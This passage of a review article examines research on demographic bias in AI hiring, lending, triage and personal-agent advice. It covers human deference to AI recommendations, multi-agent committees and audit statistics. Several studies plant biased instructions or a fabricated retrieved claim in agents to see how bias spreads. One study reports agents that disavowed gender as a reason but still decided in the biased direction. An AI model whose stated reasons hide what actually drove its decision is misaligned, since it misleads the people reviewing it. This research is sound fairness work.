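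Deference to the recommendations explains these results better than prejudice. Participants followed the recommendations whichever group the recommendations favoured, and neither participants' beliefs about race and status nor their hiring experience made a detectable difference. Their opinion of the recommendations did matter, but some who considered them poor or unimportant still followed them.

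Participants who took an implicit association test about race and status before screening were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. In this test, people sort words or pictures at speed, and their reaction times show which ideas they link. University of Washington (2025) describes the result as a 13% drop in bias, but choosing more of these candidates makes the outcome fairer only when the recommendations lean towards the stereotype. If they lean the other way, it could make the imbalance worse.

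The design also made it easy to defer to the recommendation, because the four main candidates were equally good and a participant who followed it never had to pass over a better one. A reviewer might resist more when the recommended candidate is clearly weaker. The participants were also recruited online, and their choices had no effect on a real workplace, but professional recruiters may not do better. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which even experienced recruiters who distrusted AI tended to accept its feedback when its recommendations were inconsistent.

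### When a human reviewer helps

Evidence from a working recruitment platform is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Bogers, 2026) compared recruiters who searched a CV database themselves, an AI system that matched candidates to jobs, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI system's, and became fairer the more the recruiters deliberated. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommended candidates first and then searched for more.

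These recruiters could go beyond the recommendations, whereas Wilson and colleagues' participants had to choose three people from five in four minutes. This may explain the difference, although one study concerned gender on a real platform and the other concerned race in an experiment. In the college admissions experiment described earlier, the more favourable score also had no detectable effect on readers' decisions. A human reviewer can therefore prevent a biased description from leading to an unequal decision, but adding one does not guarantee it. Unlike the people in these studies, a recruiter who sees only a summary cannot check it against the applicant's full record. Nghiem and colleagues used only models as second readers, so the effect of their summaries on recruiters is untested.

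People can also add bias. Pringle (2026) reports on a study by Zehra Chatoo, founder of the think tank Code For Good Now, in which people judged women more harshly than men for using AI on identical résumés. A more assertive résumé could also help a woman with a model but hurt her with the recruiter who reads it next. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, masculine descriptions led models to estimate higher salaries. But *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that employers hire women for male-dominated jobs less often when their cover letters sound less feminine.

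## Experiments on agents that decide about people

In most of the audits so far, a model read a file and answered once. Before it decides, an agent can also reason in writing, ask for missing information, look things up with tools and consult other agents. Each of these steps could widen or narrow a gap between groups.

Asking a model to write out its reasons may reduce bias by making it check an applicant's qualifications one by one, or increase bias by leading it to justify a first impression. In Tan and colleagues' Singapore audit, asking for reasons tended to increase bias, though the effect varied among the 18 models. When Gerszberg and colleagues asked for reasons, gender bias did not consistently fall, but the models became up to 40% less likely to hire anyone. Selecting fewer people can itself worsen the impact ratio, as the invented pools of applicants showed.

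An agent that can request information may replace an assumption with a fact, such as why an applicant left a job. But if it requests more proof from one group, it creates extra work for that group's members, even if it approves them equally often. Tools bring in outside evidence, which may also be biased. An agent that searched the web for an applicant's name could find the kind of background-check advertisements that Sweeney found beside Black-sounding names. A second agent may correct the first one's mistake or repeat it.

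### AgentFairBench

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, tested models with prompts that imitate some of these steps. They invented 48 profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage, and presented each one under six names, one for each combination of race or ethnicity (White, Black or Hispanic) and gender (male or female). The model had to make a yes-or-no decision (advance the applicant, approve the loan, escalate the patient) and score job applicants out of 100, or loan terms and medical urgency from 1 to 5.

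| Condition | What the prompt added |
|---|---|
| Direct | Decide straight away |
| Length control | Extra text as long as the reasoning instruction, with no request to reason |
| Reasoning | Think step by step, then decide |
| Panel | Play an advocate and a sceptical reviewer, reach a consensus, then decide |
| Information request | Ask for one more piece of information if needed, then decide |

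Every condition was a single call to a model, and no tool ran. One model played both people on the "panel", and a model that asked for information received none. The experiment therefore tests prompts that ask for agent-like behaviour. It does not show what happens when an agent looks something up or talks to another agent.

Four models made 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026. Anthropic's Haiku and the open model Llama 3.1 8B made decisions in all three areas. The reported results for Anthropic's Sonnet and Fable cover only hiring, in the direct and panel conditions. The researchers ran each prompt two or three times to see how much the answers varied when the prompt stayed the same.

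### Why six groups always look unequal

An earlier draft of the study wrongly reported a substantial disparity. For each profile, Morla and colleagues took the difference between the highest and lowest of the six groups' scores. To measure noise, they ran the same prompt twice and took the difference between the two scores. The difference between groups was about 2.4 times the difference between repeated runs, and they interpreted this as bias.

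The highest and lowest of six scores are usually further apart than two scores from the same source. If a model's scores for one applicant follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, two runs differ by 1.128σ on average, while the highest and lowest of six runs differ by 2.534σ, about 2.25 times as much. If σ is 4 points and names have no effect, two runs will differ by about 4.5 points on average, but the highest and lowest of six runs under six names will differ by about 10. The disparity in the draft was almost exactly what this calculation predicts with no bias.

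Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model approves an applicant with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and six runs are not unanimous with probability 1 − p⁶ − (1 − p)⁶. When p is 0.1, the first probability is 18% and the second is 47%, which is 2.6 times as high. Suppose an auditor counts the cases in which the decision differs among six names, and compares that count with how often two repeated runs disagree. The auditor will wrongly find bias in a model that ignores names.

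To correct this, Morla and colleagues used the repeated runs to estimate how far apart six scores would fall by chance for each profile. They then divided the observed spread of six scores by that noise estimate, so a ratio of 1 means the spread is no larger than noise. In the new data, 32 of 40 results were above 1 under the old comparison and 10 under the corrected one. Those 10 were mostly due to Llama, whose scores varied so little between runs that its noise estimate was close to zero. Among results with a usable noise estimate, the median ratio was 0.88.

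### Four small differences in hiring

The researchers also tested whether the same groups kept scoring higher or lower. They shuffled the six group labels within each profile 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled group averages were as far apart as the real ones.

Of 34 combinations of model, area and condition, four showed a consistent order among the name groups' scores after correction for the number of tests. All four were in hiring, two with Sonnet and Llama answering directly and two with Sonnet and Fable playing a panel. In each, white men's names had the lowest average score, 1.44 to 2.67 points below the highest group. The group effect was 0.16 to 0.31 times the standard deviation of the noise, so rerunning a prompt typically moved a score more than changing the name did.

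Gao and colleagues found the same direction in most newer models when they asked a single question. Two of the four differences appeared in direct answers, so they didn't depend on agent-like instructions. Sonnet, answering directly, advanced 50.0% of applications with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's, an impact ratio of 0.77. But with 24 profiles run twice each, the gap is only about seven decisions. Each group also had only five first names, so the design can't separate a reaction to a group from a reaction to particular names. Haiku with step-by-step reasoning put Black men's names lowest, by 4.54 points, but this result narrowly missed significance.

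Morla and colleagues predicted two effects from their own theory. In the first, which they call masking, a model treats groups alike in its text but still acts unequally. In the second, disparities grow as prompts become more agent-like. Neither effect appeared as predicted. The corrected ratio didn't climb from the direct condition to the information request, except in Llama's lending decisions, where it rose from 0.88 to 2.40 at the last step. The length control gave similar results to the other conditions, so prompt length didn't explain much either.

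The experiments were a weak test of both predictions. The researchers saved only decisions, scores and requests for information, so they had no text to compare with the actions. In the test for growth, the hiring experiment would have detected a shift of 0.8 noise standard deviations 98% of the time, but a shift of 0.5 only 66% of the time. The lending and triage results are even less informative. Haiku approved 94% of the borderline loans, which left little room for a name to change the decision, and a clinician who reviewed the triage profiles objected that triage prioritizes patients rather than turning them away.

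Requests for more information also did not differ reliably between groups. Haiku requested more information about 16.7% of job applicants with Black women's names, 13.3% of those with Black men's names, 10.0% of those with White men's names and 8.3% of those in each of the other three groups. Shuffling the labels produced differences at least that large 78% of the time.

### A committee of agents

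In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran hiring committees in which each member was a separate agent. A technical lead, a developer and a recruiter screened each applicant, and those who passed went to three executives. The agents first judged each applicant independently, and if their votes differed, they debated. The researchers altered real CVs to add names, national or ethnic identities, university rank or a career gap, and collected 311,494 records from three models.

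The agents' notes and requests differed between versions of the CV, but their hiring rates differed little. GPT-5.4-mini raised concerns about employment gaps in 94% of its private assessments of CVs with a gap and 32% of those without. All three models scored applicants from top universities higher than those from the lowest tier, but hired them only one or two percentage points more often.

Some of that contrast arises because a CV with a gap gives an agent something to mention, and because the prompt asked for a private assessment that the agent might not otherwise have written. The committees also hired nearly everyone, so differences in scores could hardly affect who was hired. In a follow-up experiment with the same set-up, the hiring rate was 92.5% before any attempt to reduce bias.

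One comparison suggests that a committee can create a difference that a single agent doesn't show. When GPT-5.4-mini judged British applicants alone, it requested further investigation of more than 87% of both White and Black applicants. In a committee, the rates were 30.5% for White applicants and 35.7% for Black applicants. The agents could only request an investigation, and nobody carried one out. In a real system, the extra requests could delay some applicants or require more documents from them, even if the final hiring rates were equal.

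Zhao and colleagues then tried to make the process fairer. A general reminder to avoid bias raised their overall index of unfairness from 8.59 to 10.07. Specific instructions, such as not to treat a career gap as a risk without job-related evidence, lowered it to 2.38. The index combines measures that the researchers chose, so these figures can't be converted into a number of jobs.

### The procedure also decides who gets through

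Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, split résumé screening between two agents. One saw only the résumé and represented the applicant, while the other saw only the job posting, asked questions and judged the fit. They exchanged messages until a fixed rule passed or rejected the application. Borderline cases took about nine model calls on average. The ordinary procedure, used for comparison, was a single call that read both documents, scored the match from the employer's and the applicant's side, and passed anyone whose two scores averaged at least 0.75.

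The test set had 200 job postings, each paired with a strong, a borderline and a weak résumé, for 600 posting-résumé pairs. With two agents, GPT-5.5's pass rate rose from 33.3% to 39.3%, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 34.0% to 35.5%. GPT-5.5 stopped passing six strong applications and started passing 42 borderline ones, while Opus stopped passing 15 applications and started passing 24 others.

Gao and Jiang then lowered the cut-off for the single call until both procedures passed about the same number of borderline applications. Over three runs with GPT-5.5, 43 applications passed every time with one call and 36 with two agents, but only 24 were on both lists. Repeated runs of the same procedure agreed much more than runs of different procedures, so chance doesn't explain this well. No cut-off for the single call reproduced the two-agent list.

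Besides adding conversation, the two-agent version made more calls, used a stricter decision rule and rejected 203 pairs at the start because the listed skills barely overlapped. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered, or which procedure chose better applicants. The résumés had placeholder names, and Gao and Jiang compared no demographic groups, so the results don't show whether two-agent screening is fairer or less fair. They do show that the procedure, as well as the model, determines who reaches a human reviewer. An employer that audits a model with one call and then installs it as a pair of agents has audited a different selection process from the one it uses, even if the pass rate stays the same.

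### Does bias grow when agents talk?

Several experiments show that a biased decision can spread through a group of agents after researchers introduce it. There is much less evidence that discussion alone makes decisions about people more unequal, and the largest figures for amplification come from stereotype tests.

In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) planted the bias most directly. Groups of five agents predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, would reoffend, or would return to hospital, using 1,000 records for each task. The researchers replaced some agents' answers with "true" for every man and "false" for every woman, and added an openly sexist reason, such as that a candidate "cannot earn more than $50,000 because she is a woman".

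The effect of false or biased answers depended heavily on how the agents were arranged. When agents worked in a chain, each seeing only the previous one's answer, a single false answer could widen the gap between men and women in correct positive predictions by up to 70 percentage points with Qwen3-8B. When all five agents saw each other's answers and voted, the largest increase was 25 points, and that required false answers from four of them. In a star, where one agent exchanges answers with four others, a biased answer from the centre had far more influence than one from the edge.

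Not every model followed the planted bias. Gemma-4-26B often moved away from it in a chain. Gemma-4-12B's fairness score barely changed in a chain, yet a false answer from the fourth agent flipped up to 20% of the final decisions. Many of these flips cancelled out in the group figures, as happened with the résumé summaries. Some Qwen3-8B agents explicitly rejected gender as a reason and still changed their decision in the biased direction. They dismissed a woman's education or investment income as too weak, although they had accepted the same evidence before, so a reader who checked only the stated reasons could miss the bias.

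*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simulated hiring panel in which one agent followed an ethnically biased prompt for two rounds. The other agents adopted the bias and kept it after the researchers removed the prompt.

*Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether biased agents do more harm together than separately. The agents predicted which students would fail a course, using 395 records for mathematics and 649 for Portuguese. The researchers secretly instructed some agents to favour women or men in borderline cases. They measured the effect by adding the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's.

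In one version, one agent explained patterns in the data, a second made predictions, and a third, the judge, settled disagreements between those predictions and those of a conventional statistical model. The table gives the effect of instructions to favour women in the mathematics data. The first column gives the sum of the effects of biasing one agent at a time.

| Model | Three separate effects, added | All three agents biased |
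|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini-3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.194 | 0.143 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that agents acting together amplify bias by more than the sum of their separate effects. Gemini-3's results fit that conclusion well, but in three of the five models the combined effect was smaller than the sum. The statistical model helped limit the bias. When only the predicting agent was biased, Gemini-3's effect was 0.476 without the statistical model and the judge, and 0.077 with them.

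### Groups with no planted bias

Employers and lenders are unlikely to give their agents secret instructions to favour men, so an experiment in which ordinary models talk to each other is more relevant to them. For *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025), Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues built 20 groups of three different models from a pool of ten. Twelve groups predicted income for 488 people and eight predicted credit risk for 763, using about 48,000 model calls. The models discussed each case for up to five rounds, usually until they agreed. The researchers compared each group with its individual members on several gaps between men and women.

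Discussion usually reduced the gaps. The median gap in accuracy shrank by 3% for income and 8% for credit. The gap in true positive rates (the share of actual high earners, or of actual high-risk borrowers, that the system identified) shrank by a median of 80% in both. But in some groups of agents the gaps grew much larger, about tenfold in extreme cases. The agents in one group had accuracy gaps of 10.8 to 11.5 points individually and about 13.5 points together.

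These extremes should be read with some caution. The largest multiples can come from members that were almost perfectly fair, since a rise from half a point to five points is a tenfold increase. In a test of 488 people, fewer than a dozen changed answers can move an accuracy gap by two points. The individual models were also told not to give reasons, while the models in discussion had to give them, so some of the change may come from writing reasons rather than from discussion. Madigan and colleagues are still right that a lender can't predict how fair a group will be from tests of its individual members.

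Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, report that bias grew in every arrangement of agents they tried. They used 70 scenarios, such as visa applications and organ transplants, each with three candidates who differed in age, gender and race. The agents, built on eight models and usually arranged four in a row, each divided a probability of 1 among the candidates and passed on their reasoning. The paper measures bias with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all three candidates get equal shares and rises as one gets more. For example, it is 0.267 for shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and 0.400 for shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

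A rising Gini coefficient means that the agents became more confident in their favourite, whoever that was. If they grew more confident about a young Black woman in one scenario and an old white man in the next, the coefficient would rise in both without any group losing overall. Across the 70 scenarios, the last agent in a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents did favour younger people, women and Black people. But the count leaves out the earlier agents' choices, so it doesn't show that the preference grew along the chain. The prompts also told the agents to consider age, race and gender, which a real employer's prompt should not do.

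In one visa case, Li and colleagues inserted a claim that young people often produce innovative achievements, presented as if the system had retrieved it from a document. The first agent then strongly favoured the youngest applicant, and the later agents favoured that applicant even more. This is only one case, but it shows how a search result could start a bias that none of the agents had shown without it.

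The largest figures come from *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2025), in which groups of agents answered questions from *BBQ*, *CrowS-Pairs* and *StereoSet*. The paper reports that communication between agents produced new bias in up to 70% of conversations, spread it to more than 80% of agents and more than tripled the number of stereotyped answers. Because these benchmarks test for stereotypes, the results show amplification in text rather than in decisions about people.

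The results also depended heavily on the agents' roles. With no assigned social group, GPT-4.1-mini avoided stereotypes on 93.1% of *BBQ* questions when it answered alone, and cooperative groups of four did so at the same rate. When agents represented rival social groups and had to compete, the figure fell to 26.7%. The scoring is also strict, because one stereotyped answer among four agents counts against the whole group. If four agents answered independently and each avoided stereotypes 90% of the time, all four would do so only 66% of the time.

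Nguyen and colleagues found that agents with more connections gave more stereotyped answers, whereas Chataigner and colleagues found that a well-connected group resisted a biased decision better than a chain of agents did. The scoring may explain much of the disagreement. Under Nguyen and colleagues' rule, one agent that picks up a stereotype is enough for the result to count as stereotyped, and more connections give it more chances to do so. In Chataigner and colleagues' connected groups, the majority can outvote a biased agent. A lender that chose its system by the stereotype test might pick the chain, where one bad judgement harms the final decision most.

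## Experiments on agents that act for a person

A screening agent works for the employer, while a personal agent works for the person whose details it holds. It might book their travel, compare insurance policies or write to businesses for them. In September 2026, Meta introduced a personal agent called Muse and OpenAI introduced one called Dots.

Suppose a woman asks her agent to book a flight and doesn't mention the price. The agent guesses from her name, her neighbourhood or the way she writes that she would rather save money, so it books a cheaper flight with two stops, although a non-stop one was available. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar example to introduce their study, *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*. Nobody has rejected her, but she has lost several hours because of an assumption about people like her, and she may never learn that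 the faster flight existed. The agent may make the same assumption about her next hotel or insurance policy.

When an agent makes different choices for different users, it is harder to tell whether the difference is harmful than it is in hiring. Every job applicant wants the interview, but some travellers prefer the cheap, slow flight. A convincing test has to state what the user wants, or measure something every user wants, such as a task done correctly.

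### Models that play a member of a group

The best-known experiments approach the problem indirectly, by having a model play a person from some group and make that person's choices. *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Li, Shirado and Das, 2025) did this with Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and four generations of OpenAI models. The characters decided whether to evacuate before a possible flood, join a protest against official advice, or share a negative article about an opposing candidate, and whether to train as an astronaut or a plumber.

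For each situation, the model wrote 100 characters for every gender, racial group and political position in the study, then played each one and picked an action. The researchers measured the demographic parity difference,

max(r) − min(r)

where r is the share of a group's characters who took the action. This is the decision gap between the two groups that are furthest apart. When GPT-4o played the characters, 1 of 100 Asian characters joined the protest and all 100 Black characters did, a difference of 0.99.

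The researchers also tested the models' stated views by describing the same situations, saying what someone had done, and asking which group that person most likely belonged to. The models could answer "unknown." The table gives averages over the 12 combinations of situation and trait (gender, race or politics).

| Model | Difference in stated views | Difference in actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.808 | 0.069 |
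| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.741 | 0.549 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.000 | 0.513 |
| GPT-4o | 0.083 | 0.549 |

GPT-4o's average difference of 0.083 comes from a single question, for which it named a liberal as the protester all 500 times. That is a difference of 1 in one combination, which averages to 0.083 across all 12. Its actions, however, differed significantly in 11 of the 12 combinations. Hofmann and colleagues found a similar split between stated views and decisions in their dialect experiments.

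The comparison is uneven because the models could answer "unknown" to the question but had to choose an action in the role play. Most of GPT-3's characters behaved alike regardless of their descriptions, so its small difference in actions isn't evidence of fairness.

Much of the stereotyping seems to enter when the model writes the character. In the flood scenario, the instructions asked the model to describe how likely the person would be to evacuate. If it describes a woman as cautious and a man as stubborn, it has largely determined their decisions before it plays either of them. When Li and colleagues removed that instruction, GPT-4o's gender and race gaps in this scenario disappeared.

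### An atlas of everyday decisions

Alexander and colleagues extended this method to daily life. They took activities from the American Time Use Survey, which sorts how Americans spend their day into 17 domains. For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote a choice between two reasonable actions. GPT-5.4 then played 20 characters from each group. The resulting atlas has 506 scenarios, from all 17 domains, in which the groups behaved differently.

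In one scenario, a person with a spreading rash can book a same-day appointment in an app or phone a smaller clinic nearby. Of the 20 Asian characters, 18 used the app, while none of the 20 Native American or 20 Pacific Islander characters did. A personal agent that made the same assumption about a Native American user might text a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate. The user would then have less evidence if they asked for a refund.

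The atlas shows how many kinds of decision can produce such gaps, but not how often they occur, because the search kept only scenarios with gaps. If a scenario produced no significant difference, GPT-5.4 could see the result and write another, with a limit of three attempts.

Some of the gaps may also be due to chance, because the highest and lowest of several groups usually differ even when the model ignores the group, as in AgentFairBench. The significance test accounts for this, but three attempts at a 5% threshold produce at least one false positive about 14% of the time. The researchers tried 804 combinations of activity and trait, so about 115 could have entered the atlas by chance if no groups really differed, which is too few to explain the 506 it contains.

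Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max reproduced the order of the groups in more than 90% of the 306 scenarios the researchers reran. But both models played the characters GPT-5.4 had written, so they may simply have followed the same stereotyped descriptions.

The researchers then showed 500 American adults pairs of scenarios and asked which one more urgently needed a review for bias. Across 8,010 comparisons, participants gave larger gaps higher priority only when the groups were political. Some participants excused gaps because they found the stereotype believable. In one scenario, a stranger tries the front door handle. Female characters set off an outdoor siren 16 times out of 20, and male characters 3 times. One participant objected that this made women look scared, while another thought it "definitely fits". In another scenario, male characters called caregivers more often than female characters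 did, and one participant doubted the numbers because they believed women are "more attentive to children's needs".

A company that relies on users to report biased behaviour may therefore hear least about the stereotypes its users share.

### When the agent does worse work

In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2025) gave agents tasks they could fail, unlike the choices in the atlas, which have no right answer. They told three models to act as one of 23 kinds of person, using the words "From now on, you are". The models then planned household chores in a simulator, shopped online, played a card game, ran computer commands and queried a database. The largest drop was 26.2 percentage points, in DeepSeek-V3's card game score, which fell from 71.2% to 45.0% when the model was told to act as a person from Africa.

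An agent's help is itself a resource. If an agent completed 71 of 100 tasks for one customer and 45 of 100 for another, the second customer would get about 63% as much successful help for the same subscription. This would be a quality-of-service harm. It would become an allocative harm if the failed task were a refund claim or a benefit application, because the customer would also lose the money.

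The experiment doesn't show a consistent disadvantage for particular groups, though. In the same card game, Qwen3 lost 23.8 points when assigned a White identity, and GPT-4o-mini's worst result among the racial and regional identities came when it was assigned an American one. DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly above its baseline on household chores under five of the six racial and regional identities. Its score for online shopping, the task closest to a personal agent's work, stayed within 1.5 points of the baseline under all six. Cao and colleagues report no significance tests, so the smaller changes may be noise.

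### Playing a person and serving one

A model that plays a Native American man is predicting, or caricaturing, what he would do. Booking an appointment for him is a different task, which the model may do as well for him as for anyone else. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that their characters differ from deployed personal agents, which may have to infer a user's traits but also have much more information about the user.

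Limited evidence suggests that it matters whether an identity is assigned to the model or to its user. *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (2024) describes a test in which Llama 2 70B received the same 31 identities, once as its own and once as the user's. Both assignments affected its performance, but the effects could differ considerably. However, the model sometimes mistook the user's identity for its own.

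Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, tested how models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o Mini behave when playing a person and when advising one. When the models played people of different sexes, ethnicities and migration backgrounds, their scores on a knowledge test barely changed, with only 2 of 720 comparisons significant after correction. But when users with these identities asked what salary to request, the advice differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons, where a 5% threshold would produce about 20 by chance. The models often suggested lower salaries to women than to men, and mostly suggested lower salaries to refugees than to expatriates.

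To test a worst case, the researchers then combined the identities with the highest and lowest averages. A "Male Asian expatriate" was advised to ask for significantly more than a "Female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. The study changed the task along with the role, so it can't show that serving a person causes more bias than playing the part of one.

In another test, users asked whether their answers to quiz questions were correct. Whenever a model showed a significant difference between the sexes, it accepted women's answers more often, including wrong ones. A woman checking her work with such a model would therefore get less reliable help than a man would.

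The role-play results therefore don't show that personal agents serve some groups worse. They matter more directly when the model's task is to simulate people. Alexander and colleagues imagine a city that tests its plans on simulated residents. If all the simulated conservatives prefer paper forms, planners might cut online outreach to real conservatives.

### Advice that depends on who asks

Studies of advice avoid the role-play objection, because the model is helping someone else. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) draws on 86,000 answers about negotiating the terms of a job. In the larger of its two experiments, four models advised candidates who differed only in first name and pronouns. Every model set a higher salary target for men, including GPT-5.4-mini, which had called back men and women almost equally in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit.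 The gap was $1,594 with Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The models also ranked 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate. They gave higher priority to remote work and parental leave for women, and to company shares and relocation help for men. The researchers had 500 American adults rate how strongly each term suggested a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more a term suggested a caregiver, the more the models favoured it for women, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.71. The breadwinner and caregiver stereotype thus predicted the direction of the advice, although the researchers measured it in people, not in the models.

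The candidates had expressed no preferences, so Born and colleagues argue that the models were applying a group average to individuals, even if women do care more about flexible work on average. Average preferences are an even weaker justification for the differences in salary, since few people want less money for the same job.

An employer still decides what to pay, and the study didn't test whether anyone follows the advice. If a woman asked for and received $1,594 less, then got a 3% raise each year, she would earn about $18,300 less over ten years.

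Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, found a similar split in GPT-4o's financial advice to fictional Indian users. The model more often steered women towards cautious saving and men towards investment and starting a business. The study also reports large gaps in rupees, but these reflect GPT-4o's assumptions, because the model invented the users' wealth and their gains.

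Race can affect recommendations even when users only hint at it. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) had models suggest universities and neighbourhoods to users who either stated their race or just mentioned something associated with it, such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. In both cases, the models tended to recommend places with more people of the user's stated or implied race, and their answers obscured its influence when users asked. A Black student may welcome a list of historically Black colleges, but a student who never asked for one may not notice which universities are missing. The service was still unequal when users gave no sign of their race, because the default suggestions fitted white users best.

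### Agents that spend the user's money

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a personal agent at work. Thirteen models searched catalogues of 200 flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes and recommended five options. The models could also read the user's profile or email. The 32 invented users were all called Alex but differed in finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood.

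With access to the profile, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights that cost an average of $198 more to wealthy users than to poor ones, and GPT-5.5 had a gap of $92. Wealthy users may want better seats, so these figures alone don't establish harm. The clearest failure came when users asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash's suggestions averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had gaps of about $20. A stated limit of $200 brought the gap close to zero in most of the capable models, but not in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

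When users asked for a flight or an insurance plan without mentioning price, the agents failed wealthy users by pushing them towards expensive options. Poor users got nearly the same recommendations they would have received anyway, so these results don't support the opening example, in which an agent quietly picks a worse flight for someone it thinks is poor. The results for graduate programmes are closer to that example, because the agents tended to recommend higher-ranked programmes to wealthy users and fully funded ones to poor users. This could keep a poor student from a better degree, or it could be sensible advice.

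Wealth is also a fact about the user. For race to have the same effect, an agent would first have to rely on a racial stereotype to guess the user's wealth from something like a name. Priyanshu and colleagues gave everyone the same name, so they did not test whether names have this effect. Hiding financial details nearly eliminated the gaps, but hiding only the user's job raised GPT-5.5's gap in insurance premiums from $122 to $171 a month.

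### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could settle the objection by giving one agent the same tools, catalogue and request under three conditions. The agent would play a person from a demographic group, work for that person, or work for a user with no stated identity. Names or emails would suggest race or gender, while income stayed the same. The request would have a best answer, such as the cheapest non-stop flight on a given day, so researchers could measure each user's loss in dollars or hours. They would repeat the runs to see how much of the loss was due to chance.

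Developers could use the cheaper role-play tests as an early warning of unequal service if the groups that fare worse when the agent plays the person also fare worse as users. If the gaps appeared only in role-play, those tests would be of little use for predicting how well agents serve people.

Researchers would also need to test real accounts, where months of conversation may reveal a person's wishes much better than a name does. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) uses both approaches to study AI coding assistants. In one part, models build personal websites for people who differ only in name and age. In the other, participants build their own sites with their ChatGPT accounts.

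## Evidence from systems in use

An employer that buys a hiring product may not know which model it uses or what prompt it sends to that model. Outsiders know even less, and only a few studies have followed real applicants through a real system.

Some recruitment products use language models. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, introduced in 2024, turns a recruiter's notes about a job into a list of qualifications, searches for people who meet them and drafts messages. The recruiter decides whom to contact, but chooses largely among people the agent has found. The recruitment platform Talenteria uses OpenAI's ChatGPT for job descriptions, emails, a chatbot and initial screening, according to *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation by Privacy International. Other products do similar work but may not use a language model. Workday's Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in an application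 with those in the job posting and rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", as described in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (US District Court for the Northern District of California).

Employers told the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, that they mostly use automated tools early in hiring, before anyone at the company speaks to the applicant. They use these tools for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate roles, where CVs are short. A common estimate is that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms. It comes from a 2021 report, published before ChatGPT's release, so it can't show how many use language models.

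### One vendor, 156 employers

The largest study of a screening system in use concerns a tool that is not a language model. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for employers. The records cover about 3.4 million people who made 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

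Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 short online games, which pymetrics used to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5 out of 1. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of applicants per position, and employers typically rejected the rest.

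The study can show whether screening produces unequal results in practice and whether an ordinary audit would detect them, but not whether stereotypes in text lead to unequal decisions. No one could run a stereotype test on such a system, because it produces no text and takes no names as input.

Across all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from White people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published similar results. But US guidelines apply the test to each job. Bommasani and colleagues repeated the test for every position where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference remained statistically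 significant after correcting for the number of positions.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to such positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Further applications recommended, had the group matched the most-selected one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

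An invented example with two positions shows how pooling can hide a disparity.

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both pooled | 820 of 1,500 (55%) | 880 of 1,500 (59%) | 0.93 |

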